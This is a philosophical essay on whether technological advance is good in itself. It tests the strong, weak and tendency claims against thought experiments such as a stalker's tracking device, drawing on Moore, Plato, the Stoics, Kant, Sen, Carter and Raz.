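# Is technological advance good in itself? How to judge the claim, and why progress needs a standard of value outside technology

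## What is being claimed when technology is called good in itself

Nearly everyone agrees that many inventions, such as ploughs, anaesthetics and electric light, have done people good. The dispute is over why they are good, and whether a gain in technical power is good simply because it is a gain. People who think it is can count a new device's greater power in its favour before they know how it will be used. Those who disagree first want to know what the power will be used for.

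Whether people think technology is good in itself affects how they want public money spent. Benjamin Steyn's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *The Value of Technology Versus Nature* (2023), draws on his work on science policy as a British civil servant. Some of the people he met wanted the state to fund space travel and quantum computing whether or not the public would clearly benefit. Others cared about such projects only so far as they brought prosperity or served national defence. Steyn thinks people in government often talk past each other because they fail to separate their concerns of principle from their practical ones.

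### Technology, advance and progress

The word "technology" can mean a field of knowledge, the study of making and engineering, or it can mean objects such as phones, cars and spanners. Steyn uses the second sense and defines a technology as an "intentional functional artifact". An artifact is a physical object that people made or modified. It is intentional if its maker meant it to serve some end, and functional if it does so. An iPhone meets all three conditions. A human heart has a function but no maker, and microbead pollution in the sea is an artifact that nobody intended.

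Steyn counts an artifact as technology only if it works. Two philosophers he discusses, Risto Hilpinen and Randall Dipert, consider only what the maker intended, so for them a watch that fails inspection at the factory is still technology. For Steyn it is junk. He explains that he wants to argue later that technology is valuable, that nobody thinks junk is valuable, and that it is convenient to have one word for the valuable part. He grants that he could have kept the wider definition and written "Good Technology" instead. His use of the word therefore already implies some approval. In his sense, "all technology succeeds" is true by definition, and it does not show that the success benefits anybody. A land mine that explodes underfoot, for example, counts as technology because it is an intentional functional artifact.

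A technological advance is a new or improved device or technique that lets someone do what they could not do before, or do it better or more cheaply. A new way of stitching a wound is an example. Calling a change an advance in this sense does not imply that it is good, whereas progress is change for the better by some standard of value.

Everyday speech and economics both treat advance and progress as the same thing. In his essay *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) notes that economists measure technological progress as productivity growth, meaning how much more people can produce each year with fewer inputs. By the definitions above, this measures advance. A factory that makes twice as many land mines from the same steel and labour has doubled its productivity, but whether this is progress depends on a standard that productivity figures don't provide.

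### Good as a means and good in itself

Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else. People want a painkiller for the relief it brings, and would give it up if something else worked equally well. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has apart from what it leads to. The usual candidates Steyn lists include happiness, beauty, knowledge, friendship and love. A thing can have both kinds of value, and two people can want the same thing for different reasons. In Steyn's example, a lover of nature may welcome a solar panel because it slows climate change, while a lover of technology may admire it as a well-designed thing that works.

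The phrase "good in itself" is also ambiguous. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that philosophers had run together two separate contrasts, and Rae Langton (2007) takes that discussion as the starting point for her own account of intrinsic value. The first contrast concerns how people value a thing, either as an end, for its own sake, or as a means to something else. The second concerns where its value comes from, either the thing itself (intrinsic value) or some other source (extrinsic value). The familiar pairing of "intrinsic" with "instrumental" takes one half from each contrast.

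*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a short online essay, uses mementos to explain Korsgaard's point. Suppose a woman keeps the ticket stub from the last concert she went to with her father. She does not keep it to get anything else, so she values it as an end. But its value comes from its connection with him, so a stub from the same roll, picked up off the floor, would mean nothing to her.

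Philosophers still disagree about whether a thing can have value as an end for reasons other than its internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) lists Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill among those who think it can. Their stock examples include Abraham Lincoln's pen and a mink coat. Miles Tucker replies in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that these objects cannot have value as ends at all. On either view, the fact that somebody treasures an object for its own sake does not show that the object's value comes from itself.

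Steyn recalls the former head of a public research agency complaining about a robotics team obsessed with building a humanoid robot. The engineers could not explain how it would improve anyone's life, and did not much care. They plainly valued the robot as an end, but their devotion does not show that it had value in itself.

In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining that it existed entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. He thought that things people need only as means would turn out to be worthless, as a water pump would be in a world with no water and nobody to drink it. A ticket stub that its owner treasures for its own sake would also fail the test. Failing therefore shows that any value a thing has comes from outside it, but people may still value it for its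 own sake.

### Good of its kind

Much praise for technology consists of calling one device better than another, in a narrow sense of "better". In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach compared adjectives such as "red" with adjectives such as "big". A red car is a thing that is red and is a car. If one person sees a distant red shape, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they can establish that it is a red car. "Big" cannot be separated from its noun in this way, since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach held that "good" behaves like "big". Nobody could discover that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car, because what makes it good depends on its being a car. He was willing to call a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat without commending him.

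Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher, took a similar view of tools in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*. A good knife is "as a knife good", meaning that it serves well a purpose that belongs to knives. People can therefore be right or wrong about whether a knife is good. A cook who wants smooth slices and thinks the sharper knife is better because it cuts more smoothly has made a mistake of fact if it doesn't. Von Wright also noticed that English has two opposites of "good" for tools, "poor" and "bad". A hammer whose handle snaps is a poor hammer. A hammer that drives nails efficiently but damages the wood may be a bad one, where "bad" refers to something other than how well it does its job.

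A thumbscrew, an instrument of torture, is a good thumbscrew if it causes the most pain for the least effort, in the same factual sense that a sharp knife is a good knife. It is good only as a thumbscrew, and the world would be better off without it. An engineer who improves the thumbscrew has made a technological advance, but we can't tell from that advance alone whether anything has changed for the better.

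Geach went much further and concluded that "there is no such thing as being just good or bad". He thought it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. It was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, and Geach thought there was nothing more to ask. If he is right, the claim that an invention makes the world better has no definite meaning until one adds for whom, or as what. Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, report that philosophers' reactions to the argument have been fairly uniform, converging on two objections. The point about tools holds whether or not Geach is right, because even someone who believes that some things are good without qualification can see that a good thumbscrew is not one of them.

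### Three claims about technological advance

People who call technology good may be making any of three claims:

- The strong claim is that every technological advance makes the world better overall.
- The weak claim is that every technological advance is good in one respect, even when its harms outweigh that good.
- The tendency claim is that technological advances have mostly done more good than harm, and will go on doing so.

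The weak claim would be close to trivial if any benefit to anyone were enough to make technology good in some respect, because almost every device benefits someone, even if that person is a thief. Its defenders usually mean that technology has intrinsic value, because the new power itself, or the skill that went into creating it, is good. Proving this would still not establish the strong claim, because a thing can be good in itself and do enough harm to outweigh that goodness.

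Suppose an engineer invents a lock pick that opens any ordinary front door in five seconds without leaving a scratch. Locksmiths use it to let locked-out tenants back in sooner. Burglars buy it too, and their thefts cost people far more than the locksmiths save them. In this case the strong claim is false, because it covers every advance and this one left people worse off.

The same facts do not settle the weak claim. Someone who admires the pick can admit all the burglaries and still maintain that the new ability has some value. Someone else may answer that extra power is worth nothing in a burglar's hands, and that the only good the pick did was to let some tenants get home. They could agree completely about the harm and still disagree, so they will have to argue about value, with thought experiments like Moore's.

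Both of them may accept or reject the tendency claim, which concerns how inventions usually turn out. A person who thinks power as such is worthless can believe that most inventions have had good effects. A pessimist can admire the ingenuity in every machine and still expect the next generation of weapons to wipe out the gains. Someone could even hold the strong claim and reject the weak one, by insisting that lock makers will respond to the pick with better locks that leave everyone safer, while denying that the power to open doors was itself good. But anyone who accepts the strong claim must also accept the tendency claim, since what is true of every advance is true of most, although the tendency claim does not imply the strong one.

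### Who claims what

Andreessen's language invites the strong claim. He holds that "growth is progress", that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that technology is growth's only perpetual source, and he calls advancing technology "one of the most virtuous things that we can do". A reporter for VentureBeat took him to believe that technological progress, powered by free markets, "will invariably lead to society's betterment", though "invariably" is the reporter's word. Andreessen does not go through inventions one by one, and he denies being a utopian. Most of his evidence is a record of technology's effects, such as indoor heating against the cold and vaccines against pandemics, which bears on the tendency claim. Elsewhere he writes of the "romance of technology" and sounds as if he values technology as an end. Because he never separates these ideas, refuting the strong claim may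 not refute him, and readers persuaded by his history may believe more than it supports.

Steyn argues, more precisely, that technology has intrinsic value because of the choices it opens up and the achievement of creating it, and he wants more of it "all else being equal". He also admits that technologies can be instruments of war and cause mass losses of welfare. This is the weak claim, because "all else being equal" excludes cases like a better thumbscrew, where the new technology also brings more suffering.

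Jason Crawford, the founder of the organisation Roots of Progress, is about as warm towards technology as Andreessen. But in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* he says that technology, science and industry are good "not in themselves" but because they help people to live well. His view that material progress leads to human progress is a form of the tendency claim. He does not need the weak claim. Unlike Steyn, he would have no reason to praise an invention that did nothing for human well-being.

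### From "mostly" to "always"

People can easily move by mistake from the tendency claim to the strong one, because an English sentence like "technology makes life better" can express either. They use such sentences for general truths that have exceptions, such as "medicines cure people", and then reason as though there were none. Such arguments usually open with real history. Andreessen points to the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yielding crops in the twentieth century) as a response to starvation, and to electric lighting as a response to darkness. Then some new device comes up, and the speaker treats a doubt about the device as a doubt about the history.

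The record of past inventions supports at most a presumption in favour of the next one, and that presumption should give way to evidence about the new invention itself. Even if most mushrooms in a wood were safe to eat, that would give a picker no reason to eat one they recognised as a death cap.

A speaker has skipped a step if the evidence concerns most inventions, or inventions on the whole, but the conclusion concerns every invention or one particular device. Another sign of this slide is accusing a critic of a single product of being against progress. It can help to describe the lock pick and ask whether it would be an exception. A speaker who agrees that it would be holds the tendency claim at most, and should now argue about the device in dispute. If the speaker refuses, they have taken on the strong claim and must account for the burglaries the lock pick makes possible.

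Opponents of technology make the same mistake in reverse when they cite one terrible invention as proof that technology has done more harm than good. A single harmful device refutes the strong claim but is only weak evidence against the tendency claim. Testing the tendency claim would require weighing the whole record, then finding some reason to think that future advances will, or will not, resemble past ones.

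## Testing the claim on tools for stalking and atrocity

The five-second lock pick got some locked-out tenants home sooner, so anyone who thinks that a gain in power is always worth something can point to them. A sharper test uses a device that helps nobody except a person doing wrong. People who deny that advance is good in itself can then argue as follows:

1. If technological advance were good in itself, every advance would make the world better in at least one respect.
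2. A device whose only effect is to make stalking easier is an advance, and so is a method whose only effect is to make mass killing faster.
3. Neither of them makes the world better in any respect.
4. So technological advance is not good in itself.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to give up one of them.

The first premise depends on what "in itself" means. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore pointed out that a means can have good effects in some circumstances and bad ones in others, as rain does in the growing season and at harvest. But he held that if one instance of a thing is good in itself, every instance is. So if technological advance is good in itself, a stalker's new device has that value just as a surgeon's does.

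The second premise follows from the definition of an advance, since a device that keeps a stalker from losing his victim in traffic makes him better at what he set out to do. The premise does not mention progress, so the objection that the device is not progress does not affect it. Steyn's narrower definition of technology covers only physical objects, so it would exclude a mere method of killing but still include the stalker's device.

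### Two worlds that differ by one device

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, that such a device improves nothing. We can judge it by imagining two worlds that are alike except for the device. In both, a man is hunting for a woman who left him and moved to another town without telling him where. In one world he drives around for weeks, tries old addresses and follows her sister home from work. In the other he has a receiver that shows where she is at any moment, and he finds her the same afternoon. It is hard to name any way in which the world with the receiver is better.

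The description has to exclude the receiver's possible benefits, because a reader who finds something good in the world with the receiver may otherwise be responding to one of them and not to the new power. Real tracking tags find lost luggage, and a receiver like this one might find a child lost on a moor, so the device must work only for somebody hunting a person who does not want to be found. Its maker cannot earn a living from it or learn any physics from it that later goes into a heart monitor. The police cannot use it against the stalker, and the fear it causes cannot lead the town to open a refuge that shelters other women.

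The killing method needs the same care. A faster method might spare its victims some pain, which would be good for a reason unrelated to its being an advance. So the test must assume that each victim suffers exactly as much as under the old method, and that the only change is that the killers kill more people in a day.

Nobody could build a device with only one use, like the receiver, because almost anything people make has a second use. This does not undermine the argument, which is about the value an advance has simply by being an advance. Physicists reason in the same way when they imagine a ball rolling down a frictionless slope.

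The man's new ability is the only thing we cannot assume away, because without it the receiver would not be an advance. The maker's ingenuity is also hard to assume away if, like Steyn, we count only things that people made on purpose. Steyn bases his case for technology on wider choice and achievement, so he would have to look for the receiver's good in the man's new ability and the maker's ingenuity.

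### Outweighed or conditional

The strong claim fails because it implies that the world is better overall with the receiver, when the woman is much worse off and nobody has gained anything that could make up for it. Someone who meant the claim to cover only the inventions people have made so far could object that the receiver is imaginary. They would then have to show that every real invention has done more good than harm, including stalkerware, the software that people hide on a partner's phone to spy on them.

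The weak claim is harder to refute, because its defender can deny the third premise. The defender can say that the receiver makes the world better in one respect, since somebody has a power that nobody had before, and far worse in others. People overlook the small good, on this view, because the harm is so large. This is consistent, just as money inherited from a parent is a real good to the children even though the death matters far more.

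The rival view is that power is only a conditional good, meaning that it is good only when some further condition holds, such as someone using it for a decent end. When the stalker has the power, the condition fails, so there is nothing good for the harm to outweigh. Similarly, a ticket to a concert that never takes place has no value as a ticket, so there is not even a small good for the disappointment to outweigh.

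People on both sides can agree that nobody should build the receiver. They disagree about whether there is anything to be said for it.

### Organic unities

Moore's idea of an organic unity makes the disagreement more exact. He used the term for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a life and its days. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole like this is simply the sum of the values of its parts. For example, two lives could contain the same good and bad days in opposite orders, and many people would prefer the one that improves.

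Moore's own example is the awareness of beauty. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value, perhaps none. Consciousness is not worth much by itself either, since a person can be conscious of something dull. Yet Moore thought that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, far more than the combined value of the two parts. He insisted that the extra value belongs to the whole, and that a part that is worthless alone is still worthless within it.

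The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) expresses this as a sum. If two parts are worth *a* and *b* on their own, and combining them adds a further value *c*, the total is *a + b + c*. Other philosophers think a part's value can change when it enters a whole, so that the first part becomes worth *a + c*. The total is the same, but they attribute the extra value to the part rather than to the combination.

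Philosophers have mostly tested these ideas on a sadist's pleasure, which resembles the stalker's power in that both seem good until we learn what they are directed at. In *The Ideal*, Moore judged that, for a given amount of pain, the more someone delights in it, the worse the state of things. But if pleasure were always good and values simply added up, more delight would make things better. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Supplement to Value Theory* gives the Moorean solution, on which the sadist's pleasure is still good but the badness of the whole it belongs to outweighs it. The rival solution is that pleasure taken in suffering is not good.

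The same choice arises with the receiver. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new power is worth +1 on its own and the woman's ordeal is worth −40, and that the ordeal would be just as bad if the man had found her without the receiver.

| Account | The new power | The woman's ordeal | The power's serving the stalker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | +1 | −40 | 0 | −39 |
| Organic unity | +1 | −40 | −1 | −40 |
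| Conditional good | 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |

Without the receiver the total would be −40, so simple addition implies that the world is slightly better because the man stalked with better equipment. Steyn's position seems to lead to this conclusion, because he treats the value of technology as something that one can add up and maximise, and he wants more of it when all else is equal, as it is here. He does allow that a thing's relations to other things can modify its value, so he could say that the power loses its value when it serves a stalker, but that would turn his view into the conditional one.

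A defender of the weak claim does better to appeal to an organic unity. The power is still worth +1, using it for stalking is bad in its own right, and the receiver leaves the total no better than before. The defender can then accept the common verdict on the two worlds and still hold that the receiver improves something.

Comparing the worlds cannot show that this defender is wrong, because the conditional account gives the same total. Philosophers call this kind of comparison a contrast argument. It changes one factor, keeps everything else the same, and credits any difference in value to that factor. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) sets out to reconsider the usual view that such arguments assume the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, an assumption Moore rejected. In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka (1998) concluded that the two ways of treating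 wholes can always agree on the overall value of a state of affairs, though one might express a particular judgement better than the other. Malicious pleasure is among the cases he considered.

### Is there anything good for the harm to outweigh?

Under Moore's rules, a part cannot gain value from the whole it belongs to, so the defender of the weak claim must hold that the new power is worth something alone. But a receiver alone in an empty universe would have nobody to find. A more generous test keeps the man, the woman and the receiver, but the man dies before he switches it on. The device then does no harm, so nothing outweighs the good of the new power, and the defender has to say that the world is slightly better because the man was able to hunt her down. Someone could say this without contradiction, and would presumably also count an unused thumbscrew as a small gain for the world.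 But few people drawn to the weak claim have that in mind.

The defender might instead give up Moore's rules. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context. Advance could then be good in itself when a surgeon uses it but not when a stalker does, and the first premise of the argument would be false. But the defender could no longer count a device's power in its favour before knowing how people will use it, and being able to do so was the practical point of calling advance good in itself.

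Dancy supports his view by linking values to reasons. *Two kinds of holism about values* defends Moore against him, partly by arguing that letting values vary multiplies them needlessly, and it also links values to reasons. We can therefore ask what reasons the receiver gives people. Suppose the stalker asks an engineer to build it. If power is always good, she has a reason to agree but stronger reasons to refuse. When she refuses, she gives up something of value, like a person who misses a friend's wedding to sit with a sick child. On the conditional account, she has no such reason. Most people would expect her to refuse without feeling any loss, which fits the conditional account better, though a defender of the view that power is always good can answer that the loss is too small to feel.

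Mixed feelings sometimes support the view that something good or bad in itself remains so as part of a larger whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Moore gives the example of punishment, for people who think that the wicked deserve to suffer. The fitting response to deserved suffering seems to be satisfaction that justice is done, together with sorrow at the pain, which makes sense if the pain is still bad although the whole is good. News of a quicker way to carry out a massacre does not seem to call for horror mixed with a little satisfaction. Somebody might admire the inventor's ingenuity, but that gives no reason to be pleased that the killers can now kill more people in a day.

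For power taken by itself, the conditional account looks stronger. The defence based on organic unities also depends on a principle that some philosophers doubt, as in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*. Without that principle, a defender who still thinks power is always good must simply add its value to the total, even when the power belongs to a better-equipped stalker.

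### Plato, the Stoics and Kant

The conditional view is much older than Moore. In the *Euthydemus*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1924), Socrates questions the young Cleinias about what makes people happy. They agree that nobody benefits from merely having what most people call goods, such as wealth, health and beauty. Uneaten food does no good, and a carpenter with all his tools and wood gains nothing if he never does any carpentry. Using a thing is not enough either, because using it wrongly does more harm than leaving it alone. Knowledge makes the use right, as it does in carpentry.

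Socrates then argues that a man without sense will make fewer mistakes if he does less, and that he will do less if he is poor, weak, slow and dim-sighted than if he is rich, strong, quick and sharp-eyed. So if ignorance guides their use, supposed goods such as wealth and strength are "greater evils than their opposites", and the more useful they are to it, the worse they are. Neither these goods nor their opposites have any worth in themselves. The receiver helps the stalker as keen eyesight helps the man without sense, and every improvement to it makes him more harmful.

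Plato's argument needs some repair before it applies to stalking. Socrates and Cleinias are asking what makes the owner of a thing happy, so the fool in their example mainly harms himself, whereas the stalker harms somebody else. The stalker may also understand what he is doing and lack decency rather than information. Finally, even if wealth harms a fool, it does not follow that wealth has no worth in itself, because a defender can reply that its worth is real but outweighed by the fool's mistakes. Plato clearly states the view that wealth is good only when used wisely, but he does not rule out that reply.

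In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates makes a similar argument to show that virtue is a kind of wisdom. He and Meno agree that all good things are profitable, and that health, strength, beauty and wealth profit people when used rightly and harm them when not. In Lamb's 1924 translation, Socrates then says the same of qualities of the soul. Courage without sense is only a sort of boldness, and it harms a man. Intelligence and the things people learn are also profitable with sense and harmful without it. Technical skill is one of the things people learn, so a defender who finds no value in the receiver cannot assume that the know-how behind it is good in itself.

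The Stoics, a school of philosophy founded in Athens around 300 BC, had a more general argument, which Diogenes Laertius reports in two forms in *The Lives of the Philosophers*. The first is that a good by nature benefits and does not injure, just as heat by nature warms and does not chill. Wealth and health injure people as much as they benefit them, so they are not goods. The second is that nothing is a good if people can use it both well and badly, as they can wealth and health.

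If the second form is sound, it settles the dispute about technology without any imaginary receiver. Its rule is that nothing people can use both well and badly is a good. That rules out practically every tool, even anaesthetics, which a kidnapper can use. But it also rules out health, and the Stoics who used the argument said that life, strength and pleasure are not goods either. Most people are surer that health is good than they are of any rule about good and bad use, so they have more reason to drop the rule. Even a leading Stoic, Posidonius, counted wealth and health as goods.

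His colleagues answered by keeping the word "good" for virtue and whatever partakes of it, and "bad" for vice and whatever partakes of that. They called everything else indifferent, but ranked some indifferent things as "preferred" because these help people to live in accordance with nature. Health is preferred, and so is skill (in Greek, *technē*, the root of "technology"). Ancient critics compared the preferred things to sour wine that its owner can sell neither as wine nor as vinegar. The answer also offers little to an opponent of the weak claim, because a defender can stop calling skill "good" and still hold that it always has value.

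A better reply to the problem is that health differs from tools. Two worlds might differ only in that a torturer is ill in one and well in the other, with his victims suffering equally in both. Many people will grant that the world where he is well is better in one respect, because one person, however wicked, feels better. Health is part of his life going well, whereas owning the receiver is not part of anyone's living well and matters only for what its owner can do with it. So a person can consistently hold that a torturer's health is a good that his cruelty outweighs, and that a stalker's new power is not a good at all. Comparing worlds allows for this because the comparison can be made separately for health and for each tool, whereas the Stoic rule treats them alike.

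In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant called only a good will good without qualification, meaning roughly a settled intention to do what is right because it is right. Intelligence, courage, power, riches and health, including a torturer's health, are good only with a qualification. Unlike the Stoics, he still counted them as goods. He thought that self-control and calm reflection are good in many respects and make a good will's task easier, but that they can become extremely bad without a good will. His example is a scoundrel's coolness, which makes him more dangerous and also, directly, more abominable in our eyes.

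Kant's remark about the scoundrel goes further than the conditional account in the table, where power in the wrong hands is worth nothing. A cool scoundrel seems worse than a flustered one even apart from the extra harm he does. Moore similarly thought that cruelty is worse when the cruel person takes more delight in the same pain. A murderer who has spent years refining his method may strike people as more horrifying than one who grabs whatever is to hand, even if they kill the same number. Someone who shares that reaction might conclude that the advance in method makes the world worse in a way that goes beyond the deaths. But it is hard to tell whether people are horrified by the improved method or only by the years of planning.

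Kant's condition of a good will is not quite enough for inventions, since people with excellent intentions have built harmful things. Makers and users also need the knowledge that Socrates asked for.

### Misusing the counterexample

Critics often spoil the argument by choosing a device with several uses, such as the luggage tag that stalkers slip into handbags, or the radio, which broadcasters in Rwanda used to incite genocide. A defender will correctly answer that tags also find suitcases and radios also carry storm warnings. These devices make the world better in some respect, so the third premise is false of them. Even a tag that did more harm than good would refute only the strong claim. The debate then turns to whether finding lost luggage justifies the harm to stalking victims, which is a serious question about tags but does not help to settle whether power is good in itself. Before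 accepting an example, one should check whether anyone other than the wrongdoer gains from the device.

Defenders make a similar mistake when they insist that the imaginary receiver would also find lost children. They need to find something good in the device as the critic described it, and adding a new use changes the example.

It is also a mistake to conclude from the receiver that technology is bad. A thing can fail to be good in itself without being bad in itself, and a parallel argument shows that advance is not bad in itself either. If it were, every advance would make the world worse in at least one respect. Suppose a surgeon devises a stitch that closes wounds with less pain, costs no more than the old one, is no harder to learn and has no other use. The stitch is an advance and makes the world worse in no respect. Someone who accepts the argument about the receiver but still thinks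 that advance is bad in itself has to explain how the stitch makes the world worse. Socrates denied both that advance is good in itself and that it is bad in itself when he told Cleinias that none of the things people call goods, apart from wisdom, is either good or bad.

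## Does more choice or greater achievement make every advance good?

If the stalker's receiver makes the world better in any respect, the improvement must lie in what it lets him do or in the work of making it. Steyn has an argument for each possibility, but he offers neither as a proof because he doubts that anyone can prove a thing good in itself. He starts from a feeling that he hopes his readers share. A former housemate of his worked on the Mars Rover project, and Steyn found that he admired spacecraft without expecting them to benefit him or the economy. He uses the two arguments to try to explain what there is to admire. They are the best available case for the weak claim, because each is based on a good that any advance might bring.

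### More to choose from

The first argument starts from political liberty. Many liberals hold that having a choice is good, beyond the value of whatever one chooses. To make this more precise, Steyn borrows the idea of an option set from the economist Amartya Sen. A person's option set is everything they can choose to do in a given situation.

Sen compares two people who go without food. One is starving because he has nothing to eat, and the other is fasting for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second is better off because he could eat if he wanted to. An option can therefore be worth having even if the person who has it never takes it.

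Steyn points out that our bodies, as well as our laws, limit our options. Without devices nobody could fly, travel at 100 miles an hour or look at a cell. People can do a little more by cooperating, as when they form a human pyramid so that one of them can see from twenty feet up, but nearly all other gains in what he calls physical liberty come from things people have made. A single device, such as his example of a set of nail clippers, may add very little, but the gain is easier to see if we compare a band of hunter-gatherers with the United Kingdom today.

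He concedes that on this argument liberty has the intrinsic value and devices are "just an instrument" to it. He thinks the concession matters little, since wherever people have a great deal of physical liberty they will also have many devices. But a means does not become an end by being indispensable. Someone who can follow a conversation only with a hearing aid still wants the hearing aid for the sake of the conversation.

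A defender of the weak claim can accept all this and still argue that every advance brings some good, because it gives somebody more liberty and liberty is good in itself. This argument works only if the new liberty is good regardless of what it allows someone to do. Steyn accepts that condition. In the chapter setting out his own position, he says that a wider set of options has intrinsic value "whatever one chooses to use their expanded capacities for". He is discussing drugs or implants that might make people more empathetic, but his claim also applies to a man who can now find a woman who is hiding from him.

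Sen's contrast supports only a narrower claim, that we have reason to value good options we don't take. The fasting man passes up a meal, which nearly everyone has reason to want. Suppose a third man has no food either, but could poison his neighbour's well. He has one more option than the starving man, but it is hard to believe that he is any better off. Sen himself did not think that every extra option counts. Steyn reports his passing remark that a second, identical car with a slightly faulty gearbox would add little or nothing to its owner's situation.

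The fasting man's advantage can also be explained without giving freedom a value of its own. *The importance of liberty is not in its value*, a reply to the political philosopher Ian Carter, treats freedom as an "enabler". Some actions are valuable only when people do them freely, but the freedom itself adds no value. A fast is an act of devotion, and nobody can perform it unless they could have eaten. In Sen's case, this means the fasting man is better off because he is doing something worthwhile that the starving man cannot do. Hunting down a former partner, however, does not become worthwhile when somebody does it freely.

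### Whether a bad option is worth having

Carter has done more than most philosophers to defend the opposite view, which depends on a distinction between the specific and non-specific value of a liberty. As Michael Garnett explains it, a liberty's specific value is its value as the liberty to do some particular thing, such as practise a religion or cross the street. Its non-specific value is its value simply as liberty.

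In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work, Carter (2021) starts from the fact that people argue about how free a person or a society is, and want there to be more freedom. If freedom were worth only as much as the things people can do with it, we could add up the worth of those things and stop talking about freedom. He reasons that if we care how much freedom people have, we must think that freedom has value as such. He argues that we must then also measure it without asking whether the options are good, and he proposed doing this by the physical dimensions of the actions open to a person.

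On this measure the receiver makes the man freer. The philosopher Matthew Kramer would start from a physical measure like Carter's and then adjust it for how valuable the options are, which would presumably shrink the man's gain. Carter objects that a measure of freedom as such should leave out the worth of particular options.

Carter shows what else we must accept if we value freedom as such. Someone who thinks the freedom to stalk is worth nothing can instead deny that freedom is valuable as such, and conclude that people who ask for more freedom are asking for more of the options that matter. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka came close to this view when they argued that we can say everything important by speaking of particular freedoms.

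Still, options can be worth having before we know what they are good for. Someone leaving for a year abroad does well to keep several plans open, because she can't yet tell which she will want. This gives people a reason to welcome new powers in general, much as the record of past inventions gives a presumption in favour of the next one. But the reason applies only when we don't know what the option will be. In the receiver's case we do know, because the device has only one use.

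Joseph Raz argued for the conditional view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He put great weight on autonomy, a person's control over the shape of their own life, and thought it requires an adequate range of options. But he held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue the good. An evil option adds nothing worth having, and a person who freely chooses evil leads a worse life than one who does the same evil without choosing it. The man could have had a fully autonomous life without a receiver.

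Liberals have a reason to hesitate before accepting Raz's view that bad options are worthless, because officials who accept it may feel free to remove whatever they disapprove of. But a person can think that some options are worthless and still distrust officials to decide which ones, or object to the force they would use. Those are reasons to limit government power even if the power to stalk has no value.

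Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's approach to human development with him, objected that he tended to treat freedom as a single good that people should have more of. In "Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements" (2003), she argued that some freedoms are good, some are trivial and some are bad. She added that one person's freedom often limits another's, so a society cannot do justice to women without restricting men's freedom. Laws against marital rape, for example, took away a liberty that many husbands had.

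### Whose options?

Her second point applies to the woman who moved away. Before the man had the receiver, she could take a job at a shop counter, walk home after dark and answer the door without finding him there. She can still do these things, but she can no longer count on not meeting him. His one new option has taken away a large part of what made her new life possible. A land mine does the same to more people, because whoever buries it can close a field to everyone else.

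Philosophers disagree about when she loses these options. Republican theorists such as Philip Pettit define freedom as security against other people's power to interfere. They could say that she is less free from the day the man owns the receiver, even if he never leaves his house, because her safety now depends on his mood. Carter thinks this view implies that virtually everyone is unfree, since somebody could always interfere. For him, her freedom depends on whether other people will stop her, or are at all likely to. But both sides must accept that she has lost something once the man sets out to find her.

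It is less clear how to add up his gain and her loss. Hillel Steiner holds that a group's total freedom never changes, so whatever freedom one person gains, others lose. If he is right, no device has ever increased a group's total freedom, and the hunter-gatherers were as free in total as an equal number of people in Britain today. Carter thinks instead that the total can rise or fall with scarcity, the form of property rights and how far people cooperate, among other things. That seems more plausible, since an electric lamp lets somebody read at night without taking much from anyone, whereas a minefield closes off far more options than it opens up. But if totals can fall, some advances leave people with less choice overall. Carter also believes that people have a right to equal freedom, so he has grounds to object to the receiver even though he would count the man's new option as freedom.

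The woman's loss does not by itself refute the weak claim, because a defender can say that the stalker's gain is good and her loss is a separate, larger evil. But the defender can no longer say that the option set grew, since there were two option sets and hers shrank. To save the claim, the defender has to hold that the growth of the stalker's set is good considered on its own, which means siding with Carter against Raz on whether a bad option has value.

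People often count new options without asking who has them. This mistake is easy to overlook because we tend to describe inventions by what "we" can now do. "We can now find anyone in seconds" sounds like a gain for everybody, but the "we" includes both a stalker and the woman he is looking for, and the new ability helps him at her expense. Steyn's comparison between hunter-gatherers and modern Britain makes the same mistake by pooling everyone's abilities. The remedy is to say who can now do what, and to whom, and then to ask what the people affected could do before that they can't do now.

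A door lock takes away an option from the burglar. Anyone who counts all options alike would have to say that this loss cancels part of the good the lock does for the householder. Most people find that absurd, and in doing so they have begun to judge options by what they allow people to do.

### Credit for making things

Steyn models his second argument on a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about why knowledge is better than true belief, when a traveller who guesses the right road arrives just as surely as one who knows it. Several philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Linda Zagzebski, answer that a person who knows deserves credit for reaching the truth through their own abilities. Steyn similarly asks why we should prize a designed object more than an identical one that happens to work, since both are equally useful. He answers that the designed object's maker deserves credit for an achievement.

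Steyn's comparison with knowledge may be faulty. Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Competence requires knowing what one is doing. If achievement requires knowledge, knowledge cannot itself be a kind of achievement, or it would require itself. But Steyn's main point is plausible without the comparison. We give people credit for cooking a dinner, knitting a scarf or putting up a shelf, even when they could have bought a better one.

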